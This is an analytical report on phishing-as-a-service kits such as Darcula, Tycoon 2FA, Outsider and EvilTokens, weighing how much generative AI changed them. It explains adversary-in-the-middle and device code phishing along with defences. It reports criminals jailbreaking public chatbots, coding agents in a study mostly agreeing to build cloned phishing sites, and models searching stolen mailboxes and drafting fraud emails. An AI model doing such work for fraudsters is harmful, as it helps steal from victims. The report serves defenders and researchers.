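# Phishing-as-a-service kits with AI-written lures and cloned websites

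## Subscription phishing kits and what Europol says AI has changed

Phishing is online fraud in which an attacker poses as a trusted party, such as a bank or employer, to get a victim's password, card details or money. Most phishing arrives by email. Phishing by text message, including iMessage and RCS (a newer standard that is replacing SMS), is called smishing. The lure is the message that persuades the victim to click, reply or enter a code. It usually leads to a cloned page, a copy of a real organisation's web page altered to send what the victim enters to the attacker.

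Many attackers rent a phishing kit, which is packaged software that produces the fake pages or messages and collects what victims enter or approve. The operator who built the kit also hosts it, updates it and answers customers' questions. This rental trade is called phishing-as-a-service (PhaaS). ITdaily's *AI and phishing-as-a-service drive email attacks upward in 2026* (2026) reports that Barracuda, an email security company, found subscription kits behind nine in ten large-scale phishing campaigns.

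Since 2025, some operators have added generative AI to their kits. Darcula's customers can use it to build and translate forms for copied websites, and EvilTokens' customers can use it to write lures and search stolen mailboxes. It remains unclear how much AI changes the share of attempts that succeed, the cost to attackers, and the number of people able to run a campaign. Answering this requires a comparison with what the kits could already do without AI.

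### How a campaign runs

A phishing kit customer who wants to break into company mailboxes first needs a list of targets, and criminal markets sell leaked personal data in bulk. Europol, the European Union's police agency, describes this trade in *Steal, deal and repeat* (2025), that year's edition of its annual cybercrime assessment, the IOCTA. Fraudsters use details such as a person's age, interests and location to make a false story more credible.

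The customer then needs a lure, and may use a template from the kit or write one. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 2.9 million distinct phishing emails that members of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry coalition, had reported between June 2025 and June 2026. No single theme accounted for more than 21.3% of the emails, but 73.0% asked the reader to follow a link. Fake invoices are the main exception. In 2025, about 47% of them tried to move the victim to a phone call or other offline contact, up from 7% in 2015.

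Other suppliers often handle delivery. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* describes how customers of the kit Tycoon 2FA paired it with RedVDS, a service that rented out cheap virtual computers. For text messages, criminals use SIM boxes, devices that hold hundreds of SIM cards and send messages or place calls in bulk. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the latest IOCTA, describes a Latvian group that police arrested in October 2025. The group ran at least 1,200 SIM boxes with 40,000 SIM cards and rented them to other criminals, who used them to create more than 49 million online accounts.

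The operator's kit hosts the fake page and captures what victims enter, and the customer watches the entries arrive on a dashboard. How the customer cashes out depends on what was stolen. Card details go to automated shops, where buyers search the stock without dealing with a seller. A company mailbox is worth more because it enables business email compromise, which is payment fraud run from, or in imitation of, a company's own email. Customers can also sell the access on, and Europol notes that several buyers may then attack the same victim.

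Generative AI could help with much of this chain. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can search stolen data for promising targets, write and translate the lure, produce code for the fake page, and search a stolen mailbox for invoices worth hijacking. It helps much less with delivery, where the scarce resources are SIM cards, sending accounts and web addresses that filters have not yet blocked.

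Personalised bulk mail does not need AI either, so a large campaign that looks like the work of AI may be mail merge. Microsoft (2026) reported that on 1 June 2026 a single attacker reached more than 67,000 people in over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. A script filled executives' names into two fixed texts, one asking for lists of unpaid customer invoices and the other for a change to salary payments. It sent them through Amazon's bulk-mail service to generic mailboxes such as "payroll", and an invisible image in each message let the attacker see who had opened it. Microsoft's account describes scripting and mentions no language model.

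### What the kits did without AI-written text

LabHost, which police from 19 countries broke up in April 2024, shows how complete phishing services had become. For an average of $249 a month, it offered more than 170 ready-made fake websites, hosting, and tools for dealing with victims directly, according to Europol's announcement, which Dissent (2024) reposted in *International investigation disrupts phishing-as-a-service platform LabHost*. Customers could set up a campaign in a few clicks. Investigators linked at least 40,000 domains to the platform and arrested 37 people, including its original developer.

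It is less clear how many people LabHost turned into phishers. Security Boulevard's *LabHost Phishing Platform is Latest Target of International Law Agencies* (2024) gives two counts: some 10,000 users according to Europol, and about 2,000 according to London's Metropolitan Police, which led the investigation. The lower figure fits better with LabHost's reported earnings of around €1 million, given in *Phishers caught on the hook* by RIA, Estonia's state cybersecurity authority. At $249 a month, that is a little over 4,000 monthly fees, or less than half a month for each of 10,000 users. A large share of the 10,000 probably signed up and never paid. User counts are the usual evidence that a kit has widened the pool of attackers, and Europol's count for LabHost could be several times too high.

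LabHost also helped customers get around multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a short code from a phone. Its campaign tool, LabRat, let customers follow the attack live and capture the victim's code along with the password. These codes expire quickly, so the customer had to use them at once.

Later kits go after something more durable, the access token that a service issues when a user logs in. The token, usually a session cookie in a browser, saves the user from logging in again at every click. Anyone who holds it can get in without the password or the code, and Europol notes that session cookies often stay valid for long periods. Attackers steal the token through adversary-in-the-middle phishing. A fake page passes the victim's password to the real site as the victim types it. When the real site asks for the second proof,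 the fake page shows the same request and the victim complies. The real site then issues its token to the attacker's machine, which sits between the victim and the site.

Tycoon 2FA was a kit that let customers with little skill capture passwords, codes and session tokens. Microsoft links it to an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023 and says that by mid-2025 it made up about 62% of all phishing attempts the company blocked, including more than 30 million emails in one month. The 62% must rest on a much narrower count, which the announcement does not define, because Microsoft was detecting around 2.5 billion phishing emails a month in the spring of 2026, and 30 million would be little more than 1% of that.

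In March 2026 Microsoft, Europol and a group of companies acted against Tycoon 2FA, and Microsoft seized 330 of its domains. According to Microsoft, phishing linked to the service had fallen to 1.2 million messages a month by June, 92% below its monthly average of 15.1 million in the second half of 2025. Some of that fall came before the seizure. The monthly changes Microsoft gives imply a volume of nearly 9 million in February, so the drop since the operation is closer to 86%. No other service grew to a comparable size in the months that followed. Phishing as a whole continued, and APWG (2026) counted 1,069,681 phishing sites in the second quarter of 2026, 10% more than in the first.

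Tycoon 2FA's customers lost their domains, hosting and protection against scanners in March, and most had not set up elsewhere by June. Any chatbot can write a fake sign-in notice, so the delay suggests that writing lures was not the hard part of the business. The kit was also not open to everyone who wanted to subscribe. When Microsoft's investigators tried to buy it, the operator refused to sell to them without a trusted intermediary.

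Of the three kits, only RaccoonO365 is known to have advertised an AI feature. It sold subscriptions for stealing Microsoft 365 logins until September 2025, when Microsoft seized 338 of its websites. Customers could enter up to 9,000 target addresses a day, and the kit offered ways around MFA. Shortly before the seizure, its operators began promoting an add-on called AI-MailCheck. Microsoft says the add-on was meant to scale up attacks and make them more effective, but does not explain what it did. It came too late to have contributed much to the thefts Microsoft had counted by then, at least 5,000 logins from 94 countries since July 2024.

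Those figures allow a rough estimate of what a kit yields. RaccoonO365 took in at least $100,000, which Microsoft equates to between 100 and 200 subscriptions. Each subscription therefore yielded 25 to 50 known stolen logins, at about $20 in fees per login. All of these counts are minimums, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower. But if the estimate is roughly right, the fee was already small compared with what a working company mailbox can bring in, and there is little room for AI to make the kit itself much cheaper per victim.

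### Europol's observations and forecasts

Europol has made the broadest official claims about AI in this trade, in the two IOCTAs and *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025), its four-yearly study of organised crime. Each assessment mixes reports of what criminals do now with expectations of what they will do, often in the same paragraph. The reports and the expectations deserve different weight.

In a March 2025 assessment, Europol stated that generative AI had "drastically reduced the barriers to entry" for digital crime, that criminals could now write messages in many languages, and that phishing campaigns were using AI-generated content. The assessment's passage on phishing-as-a-service does not mention AI. It describes customers sending out malicious files to steal logins, much as they had for years. At the launch, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, went further, saying that AI-driven attacks were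 "becoming more precise and devastating" (Fortune, 2025). The assessment's sections on cyber-attacks and online fraud give no figures for how precise or devastating the attacks are.

Three months later, the 2025 IOCTA listed the improvement in social engineering (the manipulation of people) as a key finding, but the support for it is thin. Europol reasons that a text in the victim's own language, with the right cultural touches, can work better. It then cites outside research in which LLM-written phishing messages had a significantly higher click-through rate (the share of recipients who press the link) than messages "likely written by humans". This is the only quantitative claim, and it compares AI text with text of uncertain authorship. Trials on people are better evidence of click-through rates than police files, which record victims and seized servers but seldom the number of people who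 got the message and ignored it.

The same assessment lists subscriptions to phishing kits and to malicious LLMs as separate goods on criminal markets. A year later, in 2026, Europol's findings still showed AI being used alongside the kits. Europol found that generative AI had improved fraudsters' ability to personalise their approaches, and reported that they used it for coding help, call-centre scripts and voice bots that screen victims before a human takes over. It also passed on "industry intelligence" that criminals frequently rely on public, jailbroken LLMs, meaning ordinary commercial or free models that users have tricked into ignoring their safety rules. Europol treats this reliance as a weakness, presumably because a provider can close the loophole or the account.

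If that intelligence is right, a customer who can already get a decent lure from a public chatbot gains little more than convenience from having the same function inside a kit. A larger gain would have to come from things a public chatbot does not do, such as putting the text straight into a working page or going through a mailbox minutes after it is stolen.

The online-fraud chapter of the 2026 assessment names no phishing kit that includes AI, and it gives neither a success rate for AI-written lures nor the share of phishing that AI writes. The main change it identifies in how fraudsters operate is the use of telecommunications equipment: SIM boxes, and devices that imitate a mobile phone mast and send text messages to every handset nearby. It explains the prominence of phishing and smishing as a response to the spread of two-factor login in the EU, without mentioning AI.

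Europol's forecasts are much bolder. In 2025 it expected business email compromise to grow as the technology developed, and suggested that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks". In the 2026 edition, it expects agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own, to raise the threat from online fraud "to unprecedented levels". Europol is inconsistent about how far this has already gone. The fraud chapter calls agentic AI a developing driver of crime, while the closing outlook says criminals already use systems that run entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement, but cites no case. Because Europol describes the underlying data as mainly qualitative, the fraud chapter's account is the safer one to rely on.

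### How much phishing AI writes

Park and colleagues classified 2.9 million emails by theme, requested action and impersonated organisation, but not by whether AI wrote them. Figures for the share of phishing that AI writes therefore come from other sources.

The most recent estimate is in Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026). Hoxhunt sells phishing-awareness training to companies, whose employees report suspicious emails that get past the filters. AI-generated messages made up 1% to 4% of these reports in the eleven months before December 2025, then 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in reporting a surge, though it also published the earlier low figures.

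Hoxhunt's method is a bigger concern than its motive. Nobody can tell for certain from an email whether a model wrote it. According to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026), Hoxhunt looked for telltale signs, including descriptive comments in the email's HTML, the code that sets its layout. Language models tend to leave such comments when they write code, and a criminal working by hand has little reason to. But the comments are evidence only of who wrote the layout. The text inside it may be older and written by a person, while a plain message polished by a chatbot has no such comments, so the method can err in both directions. Hoxhunt could measure false alarms by counting how often the same signs appear in phishing emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when almost none can have come from a model. Its summary reports no error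 rate.

The figure also covers only phishing that got past filters and that an employee noticed, which is a small and unrepresentative part of all phishing. The rise from about 4% to 56% in a single month is easier to explain by a few very large campaigns built on the same AI-made template than by thousands of criminals changing their habits at once. The fall to 40% in January also fits that explanation better.

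## Darcula: copying any website and translating the form

Darcula, a Chinese-language kit for phishing by text message, allows a rough comparison of phishing before and after AI because its operators added AI late. In 2023, its customers were already stealing card details on a large scale with ready-made pages. The operators added a tool for copying any website in February 2025 and generative AI in April 2025.

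### From 200 templates to any website

Netcraft, which sells phishing detection and takedowns, published an early account of the kit, *Out of the Shadows*, in March 2024. The company had found Darcula on more than 20,000 domains, aimed at organisations in over 100 countries. Customers chose from more than 200 templates, each imitating a particular organisation, such as the US Postal Service. They sent their lures by iMessage and RCS as well as ordinary text message.

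These fixed templates worked well. Over seven months from late 2023 to mid-2024, recipients clicked Darcula links 13 million times and 884,000 people entered their card details, according to an investigation by Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, reported in heise online's *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages*. That is about one theft for every 15 clicks, and nearly 1,500 cards for each of the roughly 600 people involved. The developer rented out the software for a few hundred dollars a week, and some customers boasted of sending tens of thousands of messages a day.

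Someone has to build each template in a template library, which is profitable only for widely known organisations. Version 3, called darcula-suite, removed that limit. According to Netcraft's *The Bleeding Edge of Phishing*, a customer enters the address of a real website, and an automated browser saves the site's code and images to produce an editable copy. The customer then replaces part of the page with a ready-made scam form and adjusts the form's look to match. The kit also produces the screens that follow, which ask for an address, card details and a login code.

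None of this requires AI. Web developers use the same kind of browser automation to test their own sites. *LogoKit Phishing Kit Screenshots Victim Sites in Real Time* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another kit that builds a separate page for each victim from live screenshots of the real site. Taking those screenshots doesn't require a language model either.

Version 3 could also turn stolen details into an image of the victim's card, which a criminal can scan into a phone's digital wallet. Sellers in a related Telegram group advertised phones loaded with up to 20 stolen cards.

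### What the AI feature does

An unmodified copy of a web page is often useless to a thief. Google's homepage, for example, has a search box but nowhere to enter an address or card number. The customer has to add a form that looks like part of the original page.

Netcraft detected Darcula's AI feature on 23 April 2025 and published *AI-Enabled Darcula-Suite Makes Phishing Kits More Accessible, Easier to Deploy* the next day. The article discusses a video in which a user copies Google's homepage, as version 3 already allowed, and then asks the AI for an address form in Chinese. The AI generates one inside the copied page. The user asks for more fields and then for an English translation, and the form keeps its layout and styling with little manual work. A Chinese-speaking customer can therefore check a form in Chinese and publish it in a language they cannot read.

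The AI fitted a form to the page and, where necessary, translated it. A patient customer with a free translation website could already do both. Netcraft says the feature lets a novice build and deploy a customised site in minutes, but it made much the same claim in February, when it wrote that version 3 let "even non-technical criminals" copy any brand's website quickly and easily. Netcraft doesn't compare how long the job takes with and without AI. The AI probably saves minutes or a few hours per page, which would matter most to customers who make many different pages.

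All the functions that Netcraft lists concern the form. None of them writes the text message that brings the victim to the page, so the feature does not affect the click-through rate. Any increase in the success rate would come from people who have already clicked.

### Small brands, languages and filters

Netcraft explains that criminals had rarely built kits for niche and regional brands because few people knew the brands and the return was low. With version 3, imitating a small bank takes about as much work as imitating a large one, mainly because of the browser automation, which could copy any site before the kit had AI. Netcraft found a page impersonating a brand called ClubMiles that appeared to come from darcula-suite.

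Neither tool helps an attacker find a small brand's customers, so small brands remain harder to exploit in that respect. Almost anyone could be expecting a parcel, but a text from a regional credit union makes sense only to its members, so an attacker without a list of them wastes most of the messages.

The AI matters more for translation. NRK found the network active in around 130 countries, far more than any customer's own languages would cover. Automatic translation lets a customer reuse one form across many of them, and victims who speak a smaller language can no longer rely on clumsy wording as a warning. But the AI has little text to translate, because everything outside the form comes from the real local website and is already in the victim's language. The form itself is mostly short labels such as "postal code", which older translation software handles well.

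Copied pages are also harder to detect with signature-based filters, which compare a page with files and code from known phishing pages. When hundreds of customers share one template, one signature can catch all their pages. Pages copied from different websites have less in common, and AI-generated forms remove another shared element, because version 3's stock forms were the same for everyone. Netcraft advises defenders to look at how a page behaves instead. The pages are also hard to find, because version 3 puts each campaign at a random address within its domain and can turn away security companies' automated scanners.

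By April 2025, Netcraft had flagged more than 90,000 Darcula domains, blocked nearly 31,000 IP addresses and taken down more than 25,000 fake websites since March 2024. These totals cover Darcula as a whole, and almost everything in them predates the AI feature, which was then a day old, so they don't measure how much the feature added. Netcraft expected the new version to become more popular than the last. A better test would be the share of visitors who enter their details on pages with AI-made forms, compared with NRK's figure of one theft per 15 clicks.

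Google's December 2025 lawsuit against Darcula's alleged operators does not fill the gap. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Google alleges that the latest version uses AI to create a fake version of almost any website within minutes. That description attributes the copying to AI, but Netcraft had observed ordinary automation doing it. Google also alleges that a group of some 600 criminals stole nearly 900,000 card numbers over seven months. Those figures match NRK's so closely that they almost certainly describe the same thefts, which took place before the AI feature existed. SC Media's *Google hits Darcula cybercrime operation with lawsuit* reports that Google requested a temporary restraining order and accused an alleged leader and two dozen others.

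### Fake websites from coding agents

An attacker could also have an AI build the whole page instead of using the copying tool. Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, tested 40 coding agents, which are LLMs that can also create files and run programs. They gave each model five versions of a request to reproduce one website from a picture of it, along with a harmless-sounding pretext. To imitate a user who cannot program, they let the agents work unsupervised and did not fix faulty code, though they reminded some models to save their code as files. A site counted as a success if it ran without errors and displayed a page.

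Of the 37 models listed in the results, nine produced a working site from all five requests and 16 produced none. Many of the failed sites needed only small changes to run. Some models, including Meta's Llama family, mostly described how to write the code instead of using the programming tools to write it.

Few models refused. Malloy and Tegawende write in their methods section that none did, but in their results section they name Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 as having judged the request dangerous. The usage figures support the results section, since Opus 4.5 stopped after about 520 tokens (fragments of words), while the other Claude models used hundreds of thousands or more.

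Most of the working sites were poor copies. The researchers compared screenshots with the original pixel by pixel, then rescaled the scores so that the closest copy got 100% and the least similar got 0%. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex, scored above 90%. GPT-5.1-Codex scored 54%, and no other model scored more than 31%. Because the scale is relative, even a copy that scored 100% may not be convincing. A good page also scores lower if its parts have shifted slightly, and the score does not measure whether the login form works.

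Darcula's browser automation has a clear advantage in copying websites because it takes the code and images from the real site instead of redrawing them from a picture. Newer coding agents can presumably make closer copies than the ones in the study, but a customer who can get a near-exact copy by supplying a web address has little use for them. EvilTokens doesn't need a copy of the login page because it sends victims to the provider's real one.

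Malloy and Tegawende did not show the sites to test subjects. A rough copy might fool someone in a hurry on a small phone screen, and a close one might fail because the web address looks wrong. The researchers also wrote the requests themselves, so they did not test how well a beginner would do.

### Outsider Enterprise

On 12 June 2026 Google sued the group behind Outsider, another Chinese smishing kit. Google's announcement, *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more*, calls the group an "AI-powered cybercrime network". The extracts from the complaint published by The Hacker News (2026) describe a more modest use of AI, in which Outsider's operators told customers how to get outside AI tools, including Google's own Gemini, to write the code for an empty shell of a web page. The customer then put the shell into Outsider, which turned it into a page that stole what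 visitors entered.

The AI therefore did some web design, while the kit carried out the theft. Customers could also skip the AI and use one of Outsider's more than 290 templates. The AI-written shells increased the number of variations on these templates, according to Tom's Hardware's *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites*. Google's announcement does not give the number of pages customers made this way. Other kits carry the same label, including BlueKit, which Malwarebytes covers in *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026).

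The Outsider kit cost $88 a week or $200 a month. Its main Telegram group had more than 5,000 subscribers, but the security company Group-IB counted only a little over 230 active users who had bought the kit. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Group-IB identified more than 100,000 Outsider phishing pages, an average of over 400 per buyer. A large rise in phishing pages therefore does not necessarily mean that many more people have started phishing.

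The FBI links Outsider to an estimated 3.87 million stolen cards and $1.9 billion in losses since July 2023, while Google puts the losses in the millions. The FBI's estimate comes to about $500 a card, which is the minimum loss that US federal sentencing guidelines assign to a stolen card number. The FBI may therefore have multiplied the number of cards by $500 instead of adding up what victims lost. The period also begins five months before Google released Gemini, so some of the thefts cannot have involved it.

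The FBI acted against Outsider at the same time as Google, with help from the network company Lumen Technologies. CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses* reports that the FBI seized the group's core administration domains, an online shop, thousands of domains registered through US companies and about $100,000 from the group's payment wallets. 230 customers paying $200 a month would replace that money in a little over two months. The FBI also used the group's Telegram bot to get information about its customers, which may deter them more than the seizures do.

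In *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier supported the lawsuit but was not sure it would have any effect. In September Group-IB reported more than 700 new Outsider pages within a month of the filing. One imitated Singapore's Land Transport Authority and was linked from a text message that arrived three weeks after the takedown. *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026), a news report on these findings, is right that the kit survived, but its use seems to have shrunk a great deal. Before the takedown Group-IB was finding an average of about 17,000 pages a month, so 700 would be a fall of about 96%. Group-IB also gives 700 as the number of new domains, compared with more than 10,000 before. If those 10,000 built up over six months, as the pages did, and the 700 over one, the fall is closer to 60%.

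The control panel may explain why customers stayed. According to Group-IB, it shows them what victims type in real time, even if the victims never submit the form, and lets them choose whether to ask for a text-message code, a PIN or approval in an app. These functions don't use AI.

Group-IB found the same pattern of file names across all 267 templates it examined, whichever organisation a page imitated, and recommends searching for new pages by those names. Such a search can still find a page with a new design, whether a person or an AI made it, as long as the kit's files keep their names. If the operator has changed the names since June, Group-IB's count of 700 is too low.

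## EvilTokens: AI-written lures and AI searches of stolen mailboxes

EvilTokens, a kit for breaking into Microsoft 365 accounts, used AI more than Darcula or Outsider did. Customers could use AI to write their lures and, after breaking into an account, to search the victim's mail for payments worth diverting. But the kit also relied on a method of bypassing MFA that needs no AI, so it is hard to tell how much of its growth came from AI.

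### How device code phishing works

Smart TVs, printers and meeting-room screens are awkward to type on, so many services let people log in on them with a short code. The device shows the code, and the user enters it on a web page on a phone or computer and logs in there. The service then issues an access token to the device that showed the code.

In device code phishing, the attacker's computer takes the place of the TV and requests a code from Microsoft. The lure leads the victim to a page that displays this code with a pretext, such as a document that opens only after an identity check. The victim enters the code on Microsoft's real device login page and approves the login. Microsoft then issues the token to the attacker's computer.

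WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET, points out that this attack needs no fake login page, unlike adversary-in-the-middle phishing. Checking the web address doesn't protect the victim, because the address is correct.

MFA confirms that the right person is logging in, but not that the device waiting for the token belongs to that person. Microsoft describes this weak link between the login and the device as a trade-off of device code login. A victim who is already signed in may only have to enter the code and confirm. Huntress, a company that monitors business accounts for break-ins, recommends passkeys, which work only on the website where the user set them up. They stop adversary-in-the-middle phishing because the fake page has a different address, but they are little help against device code phishing because the victim is on Microsoft's real site.

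The main defence is to block device code login wherever an organisation doesn't need it, as Microsoft recommends. Most office workers never use it, but some meeting-room equipment does. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) advises exempting only those devices' accounts from the block. Changing the password after a break-in may not be enough, because some attackers registered their own device within ten minutes. The organisation also has to end all open sessions and remove devices it doesn't recognise.

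### What customers bought

EvilTokens' operators sold the kit on Telegram. The service launched in February 2026 and cost $1,500 to join, then $500 a month, according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, gives the same price, but other reports differ. *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026) cites an investigator at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase who put the price at $100 to $300 a month, while SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) lists tiers from $600 to $1,500. The operators also sold some tools separately, including a $500 browser for opening stolen accounts, so the reports may describe different products.

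Roberts reports that investigators traced around $1.1 million from more than 700 cryptocurrency addresses between October 2025 and June 2026, an average of a little under $1,600 per address. That is close to one joining fee with no renewals, but also fits several months at the prices Coinbase reports. The payments began four months before the launch date Microsoft gives, so some of the money may have been for something else.

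The same Coinbase investigator said EvilTokens "completely obliterates the barrier to entry", but the 700 addresses don't suggest an unusually large pool of customers. That number is well below even the lower police count of LabHost users, about 2,000. It is only a rough guide, because one customer can pay from several addresses and several customers can pay through the same exchange. Huntress says aspiring criminals now need a budget instead of skills, and needing $1,500 may have kept many of them out.

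Customers got 44 email themes, including invoices and file-sharing requests, and an AI assistant that helped adapt the emails to a target. In April, Microsoft reported that attackers had used generative AI to match lures to the victim's job, on subjects including invoices, requests for proposals and manufacturing workflows. Huntress saw construction-bid lures that named real companies.

*EvilTokens*, published the same month by the email security company Abnormal AI, contradicts this. It states that "AI is not being used to write phishing emails" and that the kit uses AI to read stolen mail. The kit may have changed over time, since Huntress reproduces a Telegram announcement of new AI tools and found the sellers promoting AI for tailoring lures and getting past email filters. Customers could also have written their lures with an ordinary chatbot.

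Huntress also found that no two lures were identical across 344 victim organisations, and presents this as a sign of AI personalisation. This is weak evidence, because copies of a fixed text can also be made to differ. Talos recovered two almost identical EvilTokens-style emails, sent about four minutes apart on 20 April, each containing short random strings, which are enough to make every copy unique. Talos also found templates that automatically fill in the victim's city, state or country. To show that AI wrote the lures, Huntress would have to compare the wording after removing names, places and random characters.

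The two emails also show that a well-targeted lure can be simply written. The attacker impersonated an accounts contact at a Wisconsin contractor and asked an accounts-payable employee at an American life-sciences company about unpaid invoices. The two companies really did business together, and knowing that probably helped the attacker more than the wording, which a person could have copied from any payment reminder.

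### Searching a stolen mailbox

Apart from the lure-writing tools, EvilTokens' AI is for use after the account takeover, when the customer has a token and can read the victim's mail. According to Greig, preset prompts let the customer look for discussions of wire transfers, supplier invoices, the organisation's "money movers" and the best people to impersonate. The AI could summarise and translate messages, recommend a fraud, and draft an email in the name of someone the victim trusted.

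Talos cites an analysis by the security company Sekoia, which found that EvilTokens used versions of Llama, Meta's freely available model family, to score the mailbox for financial opportunities. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to translate the emails. The system then produced three fraud scenarios for each mailbox. GPT-4o-mini is a small, cheap model from 2024, so this work did not require anything near the best AI available. The advice may not have come only from AI, since *What is EvilTokens?* (Morag, 2026) describes the service's guidance as also drawing on its operators' experience.

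Security companies agree that the AI saved a lot of time but disagree on how much. Microsoft says criminals used to need days or weeks to find an opportunity in a mailbox, and that EvilTokens cut this to minutes. Huntress says it cut hours to minutes, and Abnormal AI says hours to seconds. These figures are based on estimates of how long a person would have needed, not on timed comparisons. Criminals could already search a mailbox for "invoice" or "wire transfer" without AI. The AI probably saves the most time for customers who can't read the victim's language or who have more mailboxes than they have time to read.

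Many customers may have been in that second position. Microsoft observed in April that attackers had broken into many accounts but followed up on only a subset, mainly those of people with financial or executive roles. If reading time limited them, AI could let them exploit accounts they would otherwise have ignored. It could also help them send fraudulent payment requests before anyone noticed the break-in. Both would raise the amount stolen per compromised account, even if the click-through rate stayed the same.

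Talos also examined a control panel called ARToken, which shares infrastructure and working methods with EvilTokens. Its users can read and send mail from stolen accounts, monitor all the stolen mailboxes at once for chosen keywords, open victims' shared files, and pass access to other criminals. None of these functions requires a language model. The keyword alerts are a simpler version of EvilTokens' AI mailbox searches, and a fair estimate of the AI's value would compare the two.

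### Break-ins and arrests

Huntress saw its first few alerts on 19 and 24 February 2026. A wave that began on 2 March reached 344 organisations in five countries within 16 days. Huntress responded by blocking the attackers' hosting provider in the Microsoft environments of more than 60,000 organisations. In April, Barracuda's *The EvilTokens phishing kit is driving the surge* (2026) reported that the company had detected more than 7 million device code attacks in four weeks, most of them linked to EvilTokens.

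Few of the attempts succeeded. Microsoft links EvilTokens to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations between February and September. Even if all of them had been compromised during Barracuda's four weeks, that would be about one for every 580 attacks Barracuda detected, and Barracuda sees only part of the world's email. *See No EvilTokens* (Daniel, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a post by the security company SpyCloud, mentions data on more than 8,700 compromised accounts, which supports the general size of Microsoft's count.

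The 12,000 inboxes work out to about 17 for each of the 700 paying addresses, at roughly $90 in fees per inbox. RaccoonO365, which largely did without AI, yielded roughly 25 to 50 logins per subscription, at about $20 in fees per login. All these counts are incomplete, and an inbox with a lasting token is worth more than a password, but the counts don't suggest that EvilTokens' customers each broke into more accounts than RaccoonO365's did. If AI made EvilTokens worth its higher price, the benefit more likely came from what customers did with the accounts, which a count of inboxes doesn't measure.

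Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a cybersecurity non-profit for the health sector, sued in a US federal court and got permission to take the service down. Microsoft seized 50 websites and disabled more domains, 150 according to Greig and more than 175 according to Roberts. London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, in September on suspicion of fraud and money laundering. Both were on bail when Microsoft announced the operation on 22 September. Microsoft calls them alleged operators of the service and believes others may have supported it.

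OpenAI helped with the disruption, which illustrates why Europol sees criminals' reliance on commercial models as a weakness. The weakness is only partial here, because anyone with suitable hardware can run Llama without an account at an AI company. Coinbase says the operators were also working on tools for Gmail and for Okta, whose software manages logins for businesses.

### Did AI cause the 1,380% rise?

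The figure most often used to show AI's effect comes from Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing*, which reported 1,380% more device code phishing attacks in January to April 2026 than in July to December 2025. That count includes all device code phishing, not just attacks made with EvilTokens. SC Media reported that EvilTokens had increased its own attacks by 1,380% over the previous year, "largely due to" AI, and CyberScoop described the figure in a similar way. EvilTokens launched in February 2026, so it had no 2025 attacks to compare with.

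The two periods also differ in length, so if Huntress compared totals, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold. Either way, the rise is probably real, because Okta reports that Push Security, a browser security company, separately found a 15-fold increase since the start of the year. But a large percentage increase can come from a small starting number, and Huntress probably got better at spotting these attacks after it recognised the pattern in March.

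AI was only one of several changes in early 2026. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* dates the idea of device code phishing back six years, and Microsoft found that a group it links to Russian interests had been using it since August 2024. EvilTokens then let ordinary criminals rent the technique, as more companies required MFA and a stolen password alone was worth less.

A device code expires after 15 minutes, so earlier attackers who put one in an email lost every victim who read the message later than that. EvilTokens requested the code only when the victim opened the page, which an ordinary script can do without AI. Microsoft attributes the campaign's higher success rate to this and to other automation.

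Part of the increase may come from attackers changing methods. Okta reports that it and Proofpoint, an email security company, have seen signs of some attackers moving from adversary-in-the-middle phishing to device codes. Attackers who switch add to Huntress's count without adding to phishing overall. KnowBe4's *Device Code Phishing is Surging* reports that Tycoon 2FA was operating again within weeks of the March takedown and had added device code phishing. Its volume stayed far below the earlier level, according to Microsoft's figures.

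AI may have contributed more by helping to build EvilTokens than by writing its emails. Proofpoint judges that the operators created and maintained the kit by "vibe coding", which means describing the software they wanted and letting a language model write it, and Greig reports that investigators reached a similar conclusion. That could have brought the kit to market sooner or allowed less skilled people to build it. The mailbox search starts only after an attack succeeds, so it can increase the number of attacks only indirectly, by making stolen accounts more profitable and so attracting more customers.

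Huntress's figure combines the effects of the login method, the rental business and the AI, so it can't show how much each contributed. A fairer test would compare kits with and without AI that use the same login method. If device code attacks through Tycoon 2FA succeeded about as often as those through EvilTokens, the lure-writing AI would have added little to the success rate.

### BlueKit and Athena StealthRoute

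Other kits now advertise AI too. In October 2026, Malwarebytes described BlueKit as "AI-powered" and warned that it makes convincing fake login pages and scam messages easier to produce, saying it can equip a criminal in ten minutes. Huntress had already named BlueKit in May among the kits operating on a similar level to EvilTokens, which is evidence that BlueKit is in use. But neither the "AI-powered" label nor the ten-minute figure shows that customers use its AI in attacks.

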